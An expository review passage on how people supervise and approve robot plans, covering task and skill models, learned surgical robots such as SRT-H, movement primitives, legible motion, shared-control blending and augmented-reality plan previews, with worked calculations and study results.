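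In a later project, described in *An Intelligent Software Architecture for Semi-autonomous Robot Control*, Kortenkamp, Burridge and colleagues built a robot arm to maintain a mock experiment bay. One planned action, replacing the crystals in the bay, had an open bay as its precondition and replaced crystals as its effect. It also required a person to watch a display while the robot held up each crystal. The users' checklist showed the predicted and actual results of each action side by side, so a person could check the plan beforehand and compare the task model with events during the job.

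Johnston and Rabe, of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, used the same division for remote control with delays of 2 to 10 seconds. A supervisor commanded Robonaut with equipment such as a data glove, while a program called the Task Level Assistant suggested the next tasks and tracked progress. The software was checking the person, which partly reversed the usual roles. It sent a notice if the supervisor did something out of order, if the robot took too long to confirm a task, or if an arm became unavailable. It made a new plan only when the supervisor asked for one, on the principle of "no surprises".

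The delay made it awkward to check preconditions. If each task takes T seconds and the delay is D, waiting for every confirmation multiplies the length of the job by 1 + D/T. With 5-second tasks and a 10-second delay, the job takes three times as long. The assistant therefore let the supervisor work ahead, and kept separate records of what the supervisor had commanded and what the robot had confirmed. Until a confirmation arrived, it assumed the robot was doing as instructed. If a new plan was needed, the assistant went back to the last confirmed state. In one scenario, the robot loses the use of its right arm after reaching its first goal, and the new plan assigns the remaining work to the left arm.

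### Commanding whole tasks from orbit

The German Aerospace Center (DLR) tested this style of control in its METERON SUPVIS Justin experiment in 2017 and 2018. Astronauts on the International Space Station used a tablet to command Rollin' Justin, a wheeled humanoid robot in a laboratory near Munich. The laboratory stood in for a solar farm on Mars. According to *Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics* (2026), the astronauts chose the tasks and their settings, and the robot planned and carried out the tasks locally.

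Justin's software stores what the robot can do with each kind of object. Each entry has a symbolic part, with preconditions and effects in PDDL, and a geometric part that describes the movements. When an astronaut tapped an object in the robot's camera view, the tablet offered only the commands that were possible at that moment. This prevents many invalid plans, so the astronaut does not have to catch them. But if the software has wrongly recorded that Justin's hand is full, a valid command will be missing from the menu, and the astronaut may not know why.

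A menu of tasks also covers only the jobs that somebody foresaw. In a successor experiment, Surface Avatar, DLR and the European Space Agency added a joystick with force feedback, so that an astronaut could give a robot a whole task or, when no listed task fitted, steer its arm directly. The experiment also extended the approach to several robots. In July 2025 the astronaut Jonny Kim commanded a team that included a rover, four-legged robots and Justin. A more recent system, NealAI, assists astronauts who supervise a team of robots on the ground, according to *Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics*.

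### A task layer learned from surgeons' movements

Engineers wrote the task models for Robonaut and Justin by hand. SRT-H, the experimental robot that operated on pig gallbladders, learned its task layer from demonstrations. In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained an upper level to name the next step in words and a lower level to move the instruments.

The robot performed the part of a gallbladder removal in which the surgeon closes and cuts two tubes, the cystic duct and the cystic artery. *ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) divides this part into 17 tasks. The robot grasps the gallbladder, places three clips on the left tube and cuts it, then clips and cuts the right tube in the same way. After each clip or cut, it returns the instrument to its starting position.

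Every three seconds, the upper level uses the five most recent images from the main camera to produce the next task (such as "place second clip on left tube"), a correction (such as "move the right gripper away from me"), and a yes-or-no flag for whether the robot needs to correct itself. The flag determines whether the lower level receives the task or the correction. The lower level combines that instruction with the camera images to generate about two seconds of movement.

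Hansen and colleagues recorded more than 18,000 demonstrations on 34 pig gallbladders, with people steering a research version of the da Vinci robot. To reuse each organ, they practised with clips that did not lock and scissors that did not fully close. In some demonstrations, they deliberately started from a mistake, such as a missed grasp, and showed how to recover from it.

SRT-H then completed all 17 tasks on each of eight gallbladders it had not encountered, without a person steering it. People still loaded clips and changed tools when it paused. The project's page, *SRT-H* (2025), shows the robot correcting itself several times. In one case, the clip applier was about to close around both tubes, and the upper level redirected it to one.

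*Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* reports that the upper level correctly predicted the next task 97% of the time. It was right 95% of the time about whether a correction was needed, and 70% of the time about which correction to make. If each of the 17 tasks had depended on a single prediction, about 40% of operations would have included a wrong task (0.97 to the power of 17 is about 0.6). SRT-H did better partly because it made a new prediction every three seconds, so a wrong one often did little harm. A wrong prediction just before a cut would do more harm, because the robot can't undo a cut.

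Eight successes out of eight is a good result from a small sample. A robot that succeeded only 69% of the time would have about a 5% chance of eight successes in a row. SRT-H was about 41% slower than an expert surgeon, although it moved its instruments more smoothly and over a shorter distance. The organs were outside the body, so the robot did not have to cope with breathing or serious bleeding.

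A surgeon can follow SRT-H's steps in words and correct the robot by speaking. However, the robot has no written preconditions for checking each step. The demonstrations always show three clips before a cut, but no rule prevents the upper level from issuing the instruction to cut after two. Engineers could add that rule as a separate check, but they would need a reliable way to count the clips in place from the camera images.

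Having a person name the steps may not help much if the lower level is the weaker part. *SutureBot* (2025) tested a similar division on sewing. Its upper level identified the right task 88.73% of the time on recorded data. When a human operator did this instead, the robot performed about as well. The operator was presumably naming the right steps, so most of the remaining failures probably came from the movements, and approving each named step would not have prevented them.

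*Language-Conditioned Behavioral Cloning for Autonomous Endoscope Guidance* (2026) shows the same unevenness in what robots do after a correct command. An operator named camera tasks aloud, and a learned system attempted each one ten times. It succeeded every time at focusing, giving an overview and stopping, 80% of the time at finding or following an instrument tip, and only 50% of the time at levelling the horizon. The system used only the current image, so it couldn't account for where the camera had just been.

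*From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (2026) reports that a robot using learned movements completed an appendectomy in three of four live rabbits. The learned system was in control for 15 to 34 seconds each time. In the fourth rabbit, a separate safeguard on the arm's joints stopped the robot before the learned system had moved anything. That stop did not depend on a person or task model judging the plan correctly.

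General-purpose robots use a similar split. GR00T N1, NVIDIA's model for humanoid robots, has one part that reasons about images and language at a high level and another that generates movements (Zbinden, Nelson and colleagues, 2025, *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK*). A surgeon can read the instruction that SRT-H sends to its lower level, but GR00T N1's reasoning part sends numerical features to the movement part instead of a sentence. A person supervising GR00T N1 would need some additional output to know what the robot was about to do, and that output might not match the features.

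### Valid in the model, wrong in the world

Bezrucav, Canal and colleagues explain in *An Action Interface Manager for ROSPlan* that planning software uses a simplified model of the world because it could not handle a complete one. In the gripper problem, balls have no weight and doors are never locked. If a ball is too heavy to lift, a plan to carry it can pass every check and still fail.

Some errors arise in the connection between the task model and the robot's own software. Bezrucav and colleagues worked on ROSPlan, which connects PDDL planners to robots. In one of their examples, the planner sends a robot to a named location, and a separate table converts the name into coordinates. If somebody enters the wrong coordinates for "loading bay", the plan is still valid and reads correctly, but the robot drives to the wrong place. In their simulated factory, the single action "move" also triggers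 a chain of smaller steps, including recovery from failures. The plan does not show these steps, which belong to the skill model.

The list of facts can also become wrong during the job. ROSPlan can add an action's effects to its list once the robot's software reports success. If the gripper misses the ball but the software reports a successful grasp, the list will wrongly show that the gripper holds the ball, and later steps will pass checks that they should fail. In 1997, Kortenkamp and colleagues worried that a person might take over from the robot and forget to secure a fastener, and that the robot would then carry on as if it were secure. For the experiment bay, they had the robot look for an object again if its recorded position was old or if an action had failed.

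*Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics* describes KnowNo, a method that makes a robot ask a person for help when more than one next step remains plausible. Its statistical guarantee covers the choice of step in situations like those used to calibrate it, but not physical surprises while the robot is carrying out the right step.

In surgery, a task model may lack information about what a piece of tissue is. Hansen and colleagues' task list refers to a "left tube" and a "right tube", which are typically the cystic duct and the cystic artery. One of the most feared mistakes in gallbladder surgery is cutting the common bile duct, which drains the liver, because it looks like the cystic duct. If the common bile duct were the tube on the left, a plan to clip it three times and cut it would still satisfy the task model. Hansen and colleagues guarded against such mix-ups by dissecting each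 organ by hand until both tubes were clearly visible, before the recorded tasks began. They left out about 10% of the organs because of abnormal anatomy, such as an artery that branched or crossed the duct.

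## Skill models: making the robot's movements predictable

A task model can list "insert the peg" as a single action without specifying how fast the arm moves, how hard it may push, or how the software detects that the peg is in. Engineers put those details in a skill model. An operator who knows them can picture roughly what the arm will do after approval, and is more likely to notice when it does something else.

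### What a skill contains

A skill is an action, such as fitting a peg or tightening a nut, that a robot can reuse in different places with different settings. *Learning-Based Strategy for Composite Robot Assembly Skill Adaptation* (2026) defines a skill by the conditions that must hold before, during and after the action, and by a function that produces the movement. According to *Programming and execution of skill-based human-robot-crane collaborative tasks* (2026), most authors add a layer of primitives, the simplest movements, below the skills.

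Fitting a peg into a hole is a standard test for factory robots. The table shows a skill for this task. Its steps and settings come from *A Framework for Robot Manipulation* (2018), and its end test is similar to those in *Learning Sequences of Manipulation Primitives for Robotic Assembly* (2020).

| Part of the skill | Fitting a peg |
|---|---|
| Start condition | The gripper holds the peg and the way to the hole is clear |
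| Parameters | Estimated position and angle of the hole; its depth; the peg's starting tilt; the contact force |
| Controller | Move near the hole; advance until the peg touches the surface; turn the peg to the hole's angle while keeping contact; push it in |
| Limits | Highest speed and acceleration; the region around the hole where the arm may work |
| End test | Success if the peg reaches the set depth; failure if a large force stops it first |

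Each step can have its own end test. In *Learning Sequences of Manipulation Primitives for Robotic Assembly*, a step that feels for the surface succeeds when the force passes a threshold and fails if that takes more than two seconds. By contrast, a large force means failure in a step that moves the peg a set distance. An operator watching a force reading therefore has to know which step the robot is on. The force setting also matters because too much force damages the part and too little leaves it unassembled, according to *Embodied intelligent industrial robotics* (2025).

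A poor end test can make a failed job look finished. *HexaShell* (2026) describes a system in which an AI model controls a robot by writing short programs, and includes a written skill for fastening nuts onto bolts. The skill includes a warning that a nut resting on the bolt's tip does not count as fastened. The top of a properly seated nut is at a height of 821 to 827 mm, compared with 829 to 836 mm for a nut on the tip. A measurement 3 mm too low could pass a nut that is barely on the bolt.

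*Planning Method for Skill-Based Control of Robots Using a PLC* (2026) reports that current industrial robots are largely limited to two simple skills, straight-line and point-to-point movement, which are not enough for welding, gluing or delicate assembly. Straight-line movement is easier for a person to predict because the tool follows the line an operator would expect. In a point-to-point movement, each joint turns to its final angle, and the tool may swing through a wide curve on the way.

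### Movements learned from demonstrations

Engineers can also record a person guiding the arm and turn the recording into a reusable movement, called a movement primitive. Gutierrez, Cloud and Beksi (2026), in *Movement Primitives in Robotics*, survey more than 700 papers on the idea from nearly three decades. One common type, the dynamic movement primitive, treats the arm as if a spring were pulling it to the goal. Ijspeert, Nakanishi and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamical Movement Primitives*, give these equations for one direction of movement:

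τ · dz/dt = α · (β · (g − y) − z) + f

τ · dy/dt = z

Here y is the arm's position, z is its velocity multiplied by τ, and g is the goal. The constant τ sets how long the movement takes, and α and β set the spring's strength and damping. With β = α/4 and f = 0, the arm settles at the goal as quickly as possible without oscillating. The forcing term f adds the shape of the demonstrated movement, such as a detour around a clamp.

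The software can find f from a single demonstration. It puts the recorded positions, velocities and accelerations into the equation, solves for f at each moment, and then fits a set of adjustable weights to the result.

The forcing term must fade so that the spring can finish the job. It depends on a number x, called the phase, which starts at 1 and shrinks according to τ · dx/dt = −c · x. The full expression is

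f = (weighted average of the learned pushes at phase x) · x · (g − y₀)

where y₀ is the starting position. If c is 4.6, x has fallen to about 0.01 by time τ, and the arm is then almost entirely under the pull of the spring. This is why the movement ends at the goal even if the demonstration was clumsy.

An operator can therefore count on where the arm will end up, but may be surprised by its path. The factor (g − y₀) scales the movement to fit the new goal, separately in each direction. If the hand in a demonstration lifts a part from a table to a shelf 10 cm higher, rising to 15 cm on the way to clear an edge, the same primitive rises to only 3 cm when the shelf is 2 cm above the table. If the part must end at its starting height, the forcing term is zero and the hand doesn't rise at all. Gutierrez and colleagues describe a later version of the equation that removes this problem.

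A probabilistic movement primitive also records how much the demonstrations varied. Paraschos, Daniel and colleagues (2013), in *Probabilistic Movement Primitives*, reduce each demonstration to a list of weights, w, then calculate the average list μ and a matrix Σ that describes how the weights vary together. If Φ(t) gives how much each weight counts at time t, the position at that time has

average = Φ(t)ᵀ μ

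variance = Φ(t)ᵀ Σ Φ(t) + measurement noise

The average is the expected path. At any given moment, the arm should have about a 95% chance of being within two standard deviations of that path (the standard deviation is the square root of the variance).

An operator or a program can compare a proposed movement with this band. Halfway to the hole, the demonstrations might have an average height of 120 mm and a standard deviation of 10 mm. The band there runs from 100 to 140 mm, so a proposal that passes at 135 mm is inside it. Just above the hole, where every teacher was careful, the sideways standard deviation might be 0.5 mm. A proposal that is 2 mm off there is four standard deviations from the average, so it deserves much more attention than the earlier 15 mm difference.

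The software can also adapt the movement to a new target while staying close to the demonstrations. Paraschos and colleagues trained a robot arm to shoot a hockey puck using ten demonstrations of straight shots over varying distances and ten of shots at varying angles. When they asked for shots to the left or right, the model produced movements like those in the demonstrations. However, this type of primitive needs several demonstrations, and a band based on only three or four is unreliable.

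A movement inside the band can still be unsafe, because the model assumes that the weights follow a bell curve. If half the teachers went left around a post and half went right, the average path goes through the post, in the middle of a wide band. Engineers can avoid this by making a separate primitive for each route, but someone has to notice that there are two routes.

### Predictable and legible movement

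A robot's movement is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal expects. It is legible if it lets an observer who doesn't know the goal work it out early, for example by seeing which object the arm is reaching for. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) showed in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* that movement suited to one of these observers can be bad for the other.

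Their model assumes that people expect a robot to move efficiently. Each path has a cost C, such as its length, and the most predictable path to a goal is the one with the lowest cost. For legibility, the model estimates what an observer would infer from the movement so far. If the hand has moved from a start S to a point Q, and all goals were equally likely at first, the probability of goal G is roughly proportional to

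exp(C(S→G) − C(Q→G))

where each C is the lowest possible cost between the two points. A goal becomes more probable as the hand gets closer to it. The legibility score averages the probability of the true goal over the whole movement and gives early moments more weight.

Imagine two cups 27 cm apart, each 60 cm from the robot's hand, and a cost of 1 for every 5 cm the hand travels. The robot is reaching for the cup on the right. After moving 20 cm straight towards it, the hand is 40 cm from the right cup and 43 cm from the left one. The difference in cost is 3/5 = 0.6, which gives the right cup a probability of 65%. If the hand had swung out to the right instead, it might be 42 cm from the right cup and 48 cm from the left. The difference would be 1.2 and the probability 77%. The detour makes the goal clearer, but someone who already knew the goal would expect the straight path.

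Dragan and colleagues tested this by showing people videos of legible and predictable reaches made by a dot on a screen, a two-armed robot called HERB, and a human. Participants could stop a video once they felt sure of the goal. They recognised the goal sooner from the legible movements, but the predictable ones matched their expectations better.

Exaggerating a robot's movement makes its goal clearer only up to a point. In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) let their software make movements as legible as it could, and the most extreme ones confused people and made them less confident about the goal. The researchers then limited how far the path could depart from the expected one, and legibility improved within that limit.

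For approval before execution, predictability is usually more useful than legibility, since the operator knows the goal from the plan and has to judge the path. Legibility helps people who have not seen the plan, such as an assistant standing beside the arm or a supervisor who has a second or two to veto a movement. Some evidence suggests that both affect trust. In Dragan's *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (2015), people worked alongside a robot on a physical task, and predictable and legible movement appeared to improve their performance and their ratings of trust and comfort.

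In practice, the designer has to guess which cost function observers expect the robot to minimize. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, call identifying this function a key challenge. A technician who has used an arm for years may expect it to avoid an awkward elbow position, while a newcomer expects the hand to go straight to the object.

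### Sharing control of a movement

When an operator steers a robot under shared control, the software often has to infer the operator's goal. It can do this the way an observer infers a robot's goal, by treating a goal as more likely when the operator's movement leads efficiently towards it. *Prescient teleoperation of humanoid robots* (2021) instead uses probabilistic movement primitives to predict the rest of an operator's movement from its first part.

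The software can misjudge which object an operator wants if it relies on hand movements alone. In *MIRAGE* (Sun, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), 16 people used virtual reality to control a robot arm that picked up objects. People judge depth poorly in virtual reality, so hand position didn't reliably indicate which object they wanted. The operator's gaze was the most useful cue.

Once the software has a goal, it can combine its own command with the operator's:

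u = a · u_human + (1 − a) · u_robot

Here u is the velocity sent to the arm, and a is the operator's share of control, from 0 to 1. Designers often lower a as the software becomes more confident about the goal.

Suppose the operator wants the left of two cups, and the correct movement is 8 cm/s forwards and 6 cm/s to the left. The operator's hand wavers, so they command only 4 cm/s to the left. If the software has inferred the correct cup and a, the weight on the operator's command, is 0.4, the sideways speed is 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 6 = 5.2 cm/s to the left. Blending cuts the sideways error from 2 cm/s to 0.8 cm/s.

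If the software instead infers the right-hand cup, it commands 6 cm/s to the right. Even if the operator steers perfectly, commanding 6 cm/s to the left, the arm's leftward speed with a = 0.4 is 0.4 × 6 − 0.6 × 6 = −1.2 cm/s, so it drifts right. The operator would have to command 9 cm/s to the left to keep it going straight. With a = 0.8, the arm would still go left, at 3.6 cm/s. A low value of a gives the operator's commands less weight, which smooths out a shaky hand but also makes a wrong inference hard to correct.

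The mistake can also reinforce itself. If the software infers the goal from the arm's actual movement instead of the joystick, it will count drift that it caused as evidence for the wrong cup. Designers can reduce this risk by inferring the goal only from the operator's signals and by raising *a* quickly when the two commands disagree.

An operator and the robot's software can disagree even when the goal is clear. In *Tele-Traversability*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out that a remote driver sees the terrain through delayed and incomplete images, while the robot measures it on the spot. The driver may reject a slope that the robot could climb, or steer onto ground where the robot would get stuck.

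Engineers also help operators by adding virtual fixtures, which restrict or guide the robot's movement in particular places. A forbidden-region fixture keeps the tool out of an area, as the MAKO bone-cutting robot does at the edge of the planned cut. A guidance fixture pulls the tool towards a path or target. *MIRAGE* gave each object a virtual attraction of this kind, which shortened the arm's movements. An attraction can pull the arm towards the wrong object if several are close together. Forbidden regions avoid this problem because the software doesn't have to infer what the operator wants.

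### A test with two-handed sewing

In *Confidence-based Intent Prediction for Teleoperation in Bimanual Robotic Suturing*, Hu, Xu and colleagues (2025) combined intent inference, blending and a soft form of virtual fixture on a research version of the da Vinci robot. Their software divides a stitch into positioning the needle, pushing it through, pulling it out and handing it back to the first instrument. It identifies the current step from the last three seconds of movement and applies help suited to that step. For instance, while the operator pushes the needle through, the software resists movement along the wound, which could tear the tissue, and leaves the other directions free.

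The blend works on target positions instead of velocities, and the robot's share (1 − a in the formula above) depends only on how reliably the cameras have tracked markers on the instrument and the synthetic tissue. If the markers are in plain view but the software has mistaken pulling for pushing, the robot will apply the wrong help with no reduction in its share.

Seven novices, a medical student and a neurosurgeon each sewed four stitches with and without the assistance. None had used a surgical robot before, and each had eight 20-minute training sessions. The researchers gave them a flat display and added a 50-millisecond delay, so the task was harder than at a normal console.

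| | Time for four stitches, unassisted | Assisted | Needle's angle error, unassisted | Assisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices (average) | 892 s | 653 s | 28.8° | 7.3° |
| Medical student | 859 s | 725 s | 22.0° | 4.3° |
| Neurosurgeon | 1,162 s | 874 s | 34.5° | 2.2° |

The novices also reported less effort and felt they had performed better. Differences in their frustration and sense of time pressure were not statistically significant.

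The software achieved this even though it identified the current step correctly only about 65% of the time, compared with 81% on recorded data from the one experienced user who had trained it. The gains seem to come partly from simple help. Pulling the thread and handing over the needle account for about 47 of the 67 seconds that novices saved per stitch, and during the pull the software mainly held one instrument still. The better needle angle may be largely due to a pedal that automatically turned the needle to the correct angle. The experiment, which used nine participants and synthetic tissue, provides reasonable support for this kind of assistance, but it can't establish how often a wrong inference would harm a patient.

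### A test with picking objects

Genua, Tabasso and colleagues (2026), in *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks*, tested a system that blends the operator's control with the robot's according to its confidence about the operator's goal. Twenty people used a game controller and a camera view to pick three items from a container in a set order. The software assigned a probability to each of six possible goals and updated these probabilities using the joystick's direction and the operator's gaze.

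It then calculated the entropy of those probabilities, a measure of uncertainty, and scaled it to a number H between 0 and 1. H is 1 when all six goals are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. Apart from limits on speed, height and distance to obstacles, which act as forbidden regions, their formula sends the arm towards

H · (operator's commanded position) + (1 − H) · (average position of the goals, weighted by probability)

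so H plays the part of a. If one object has a probability of 90% and the other five have 2% each, H is about 0.27, and the software has nearly three-quarters of the control. If two objects have a probability of 50% each, H is 0.39. The software then has 61% of the control and uses it to pull the arm towards the empty space between them. A glance at one of the objects would probably break the tie, but the case shows that low entropy does not always mean that the software has settled on a goal.

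Genua and colleagues compared their system with two existing methods. One pulled the arm towards possible targets according to their distance. The other left the operator in control until the arm came near a target the researchers had specified in advance, and then took over.

| | Time per item | Path length | "The robot did what I expected" (out of 7) | "I felt I was in control" (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
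| Inferred goal, blend based on H | 4.4 s | 0.47 m | 6.35 | 5.65 |
| Takes over near a preset target | 11.2 s | 0.84 m | 6.35 | 5.80 |
| Pull based on distance | 24.7 s | 2.37 m | 2.80 | 3.10 |

The items lay close together, and the distance-based method sometimes pulled the arm towards one the operator did not want. Participants often called its behaviour abrupt and unintuitive. This was the same wrong-inference problem as with the two cups, and here it came with low ratings as well as wasted time. The method's original paper did not give its settings, so the researchers had to choose their own, and better settings might have narrowed the gap.

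People found the preset-target method just as predictable as the new one, although it took two and a half times as long. A robot apparently doesn't have to be fast or do most of the steering for people to find it predictable. The study had no condition in which people steered without help, so we can't tell whether any of the three methods beats plain remote control. Hu and colleagues made that comparison, but with fewer people.

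### Policies that turn images directly into movement

An end-to-end learned policy replaces the written skill with a neural network that turns camera images, and often an instruction, into movement commands. The lower level of the surgical robot SRT-H works this way. According to *A process-centric manipulation taxonomy* (Johannsmeier, Schneider and colleagues, 2025), such policies can learn tasks that are tedious to program but still struggle to perform difficult operations, such as insertion or bending material, reliably. The paper proposes building skills from formal descriptions that experts provide.

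With an explicit peg-fitting skill, an operator can look up the maximum permitted force and the depth that counts as success. A learned policy may have picked up something equivalent from its demonstrations, but the operator can't look it up. The operator can still see the policy's instruction and camera images, and may notice a dirty lens or an instruction that names the wrong part.

The operator can also inspect a movement before the arm makes it, if the software delays it long enough. Many policies output only a second or two of movement at a time. If each stretch lasts two seconds and a person spends five seconds checking it, the job takes three and a half times as long. A program can check every stretch against speed limits and forbidden regions much faster, without needing an explanation of why the policy produced that movement.

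Some policies choose movements partly at random, so engineers can run the same policy several times on one image and compare the paths it produces. Widely different paths are a good reason to stop and ask a person. Similar paths are weaker evidence that the policy is right, because a policy that has mistaken one tube for another may make the same mistake every time.

Engineers can combine written skills with learning by putting a learned controller inside a skill that has a written start condition, force limit and end test. In *Simulation-based Learning of Electrical Cabinet Assembly Using Robot Skills* (2026), a learned program uses sensor readings to choose the settings of written skills, and may make up to six attempts at fitting a terminal. An operator can't know the exact settings before approving the job, but could approve their range and the maximum number of attempts.

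*HexaShell* gives an AI model written skills to call from its own programs. Without the nut-fastening skill, the model failed 20 times by running out of steps. In those runs, 150 of its 474 turns were counter-clockwise, which loosened the nuts. With the skill, all 385 turns were clockwise, and the runs took between 419 and 1,511 steps, within the limit of 1,900. A technician who disagreed with the skill's method or its end test could open the file and change it.

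## Showing the plan to the person who must judge it

Few operators will read a robot's skill files before every approval, though a technician could open one to see how the robot will fasten a nut. Most will judge the plan from what the software displays, which may be a list of steps, a simulation on a screen, an overlay in an augmented-reality headset (which draws virtual objects over the wearer's view), a choice of several plans, or an explanation.

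How easily an operator can spot each kind of fault in a robot's plan depends on how the plan is shown. Suppose a robot arm has to take a bracket from a tray, place it in a fixture and fasten it with two screws. The plan may rely on an outdated position for the fixture because someone has moved it since the robot last measured it. The software may have miscalculated where the hand should go, or scheduled a screw before the bracket. The arm's elbow may hit a lamp on the way to the fixture. The plan may also be sound but use the wrong bracket for this customer.

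| Format | Fixture has moved | Hand position miscalculated | Screw before bracket | Elbow hits lamp | Wrong bracket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of steps | Hidden | Hidden | Visible | Hidden | Visible if the list names the part |
| Simulation on a screen | Hidden | Usually visible | Visible | Hidden if the software's map lacks the lamp | Visible if the drawing distinguishes the parts |
| Headset overlay | Visible | Usually visible | Visible if the overlay moves | Visible | Visible if the operator can see which part the hand takes |
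| Several plans | Hidden | Visible if the plans disagree | Visible if the plans disagree | Hidden if every plan takes that path | Visible if the plans use different brackets |
| Explanation | Visible if it gives the assumed position | Hidden | Visible if it gives reasons for the order | Hidden | Visible if it states the goal |

None of these formats would have revealed the fault in the ROSA One brain-surgery robot, whose arm could line up with a different target after the surgeon had approved the right one.

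### Lists and simulations

A list of steps is quick to read and easy to compare with a task model. However, the step "place bracket in fixture" reads the same whether the fixture is where the software expects it or 5 cm to the left.

A simulation shows the whole movement, but the software usually draws the surroundings from the same data it used for planning. If a lamp is missing from that data, the simulation shows the robot's elbow passing through empty space. If the lamp is included, the planner will normally have steered around it already. An operator who watches for collisions therefore mostly repeats the planner's own check. The simulation is more useful for noticing problems the planner wasn't set up to avoid, such as carrying a dripping part over an open tray.

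### Judging a movement through a headset

A headset lets the operator compare the plan with the real surroundings. In *Communicating Robot Arm Motion Intent Through Mixed Reality Head-mounted Displays*, Rosen, Whitney and colleagues (2017) asked 32 people whether a robot arm would hit blocks on a table. Each person judged the same 14 movements in three ways, and half of the movements led to a collision.

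With the headset, participants saw a trail of virtual arms over the real table, shaded from light to dark to show the order, and could walk around it. On a monitor, they saw a similar trail with a depth camera's image of the blocks, and changed the viewpoint with a keyboard and mouse. In the third condition, they watched the real arm move and pressed a button to stop it if they expected a collision. The team had first tried a looping animation in the headset, but users needed to watch it several times to inspect the whole path.

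| | Correct judgements | Time per movement | Workload (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headset | 76% | 12.0 s | 35.4 |
| Monitor | 66% | 19.4 s | 42.3 |
| Watching the real arm | 60% | Not comparable | 37.1 |

The headset was significantly better than the monitor on all three measures. The paper describes the time saving as 62%, but 12.0 seconds is 62% of 19.4 seconds, so the saving is 38%. Using the monitor was not significantly more accurate than watching the real arm, even though participants always watched the real arm first, when they had the least practice.

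Participants wearing the headset still misjudged about a quarter of the movements. They were novices working quickly, and the blocks partly hid one another. The headset also drew the virtual arm in front of blocks that should have hidden it, which makes depth harder to judge. Some participants noticed that the overlay did not line up perfectly with the robot. This misalignment makes a false premise harder to detect, because an overlay that is 1 cm out of place looks much like a fixture that has moved by 1 cm.

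Software with an accurate map of the blocks could have found these collisions by itself, so the headset is most valuable when the map is wrong or incomplete. *ERUPT* (2025) describes a newer tool in which the user drags a virtual robot's hand to a goal and requests a plan. The user can then walk around the previewed path and check its distance from obstacles before running it on the real robot.

A preview can also show too much. In a six-person virtual reality pilot for *ReachVox* (2025), a trail of semi-transparent robots helped people see how much space the robot would occupy, but it also cluttered the view and hid important parts of the work area, so the researchers left it out of their main study.

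The preview may also differ from the movement the robot will make. Berrezueta-Guzman, Khalil and colleagues (2026), in *ROS2MR*, built a converter that turns a planned arm movement into a headset animation with about 30 positions a second. If the plan specifies fewer positions, the converter fills in the gaps. When the plan included joint speeds, the converter used a smooth curve, and the typical error in a joint's angle was about 0.00003 degrees. Without speeds, it moved each joint at a constant rate between positions, and the typical error rose to 0.85 degrees when the positions were widely spaced. On an arm stretched out to 850 mm, an error of that size at the shoulder puts the hand about 13 mm out of place, enough to hide a collision or suggest one that won't happen.

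A preview can show the right positions but the wrong speed. Suppose a joint turns 10 degrees in one second along a smooth curve, starting and ending at rest. Its top speed is 15 degrees per second. If the plan gives only the start and end positions, the preview shows a steady 10 degrees per second, and an operator who approves it may be surprised by how fast the arm moves.

### Anticipating a robot in the same room

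People who work beside a robot need to know where it will go next, even if somebody else approved its plan. In 2018, Walker, Hedayati and colleagues tested this with a drone. Participants had eight minutes to string beads at six stations and had to move to another station whenever the drone approached, according to the University of Colorado Boulder's *Augmented reality enhances robot collaboration* (2018).

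The 60 participants all wore headsets. Twelve saw no graphics and had to rely on the drone facing the way it was flying. The others saw one of four designs:

- The planned path, with waypoints and timers for the drone's arrival and departure
- An arrow that flew ahead of the drone along its path
- A large virtual eyeball over the drone that looked towards its next destination
- A small map of the drone's current position, with a pointer when it was out of view

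Szafir (2019), in *Mediating Human-Robot Interactions with Virtual, Augmented, and Mixed Reality*, reports that the path, arrow and eyeball significantly reduced the time people lost to interruptions, but the map did not. The map showed where the drone was, and the other designs showed where it was going. Only the path made the drone's intentions significantly clearer to participants than no graphics did. One participant said the eyeball brought "killer robots to mind", according to VRROOM's *AR Makes Robots Better Co-Workers*, an interview with Szafir. The team had already dropped a path drawn on the floor, because it didn't show the drone's height, and virtual walls, because they cluttered the view.

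The drone experiment compared people who could see the robot's plan with people who couldn't, so the benefit may have come from the information rather than the headset. *Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC?* (Qu, Fronk and colleagues, 2026) separated the two effects by giving 15 people a headset display and another 15 a phone with equivalent information. Participants followed a robot dog's directions through a cluttered room while hazards appeared, such as a remote-control car crossing their path. Both displays showed the robot's next 4.5 metres of travel. The researchers stopped the task three times, hid the scene and asked participants what was happening and what would happen next.

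At the first stop, 13 of the 15 headset users knew where the robot was, compared with 7 of the 15 phone users. Headset users were not significantly better at predicting the robot's next move or noticing hazards. They took 73 seconds to walk between stations and rated mental demand at 58 out of 100, compared with 82 seconds and 60 for phone users. Neither difference was statistically significant, though groups of 15 are too small to rule out a modest benefit. Eye tracking showed that headset users spent less time looking at a map than phone users did, but much of the attention this freed went to the virtual graphics, which may explain the missed hazards.

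The headset probably helped more in the experiment with blocks because participants had to judge gaps in three dimensions, which is hard on a flat screen. A robot dog's route across a floor is easy to show on a flat map, so the headset has less of an advantage over the phone.

Phones can also overlay graphics on the camera's view of a room. According to NYU Tandon's *Seeing Through a Robot’s Eyes*, 58 people used such an app to view a mobile robot's destination, route and safety zone. They scored an average of 86.5% on questions about the situation, and more than 96% said the app improved their understanding of the robot's intentions. The study had no comparison group, so it is unclear how much the app contributed to their scores.

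An overlay can help with false premises by showing what the robot can see. In *Indicating Robot Vision Capabilities with Augmented Reality* (2025), 41 people asked a robot to hand them objects. Without graphics, 66% of their requests were for objects in the robot's field of view, compared with 95% when virtual blocks at the work area marked the limits of that view. Participants took slightly longer with the blocks (11.4 seconds instead of 9.6), and their average effort score fell from 24 to 20, a small change given how much individual scores varied. A related display could help an operator notice that the robot has planned a path through space it has never seen.

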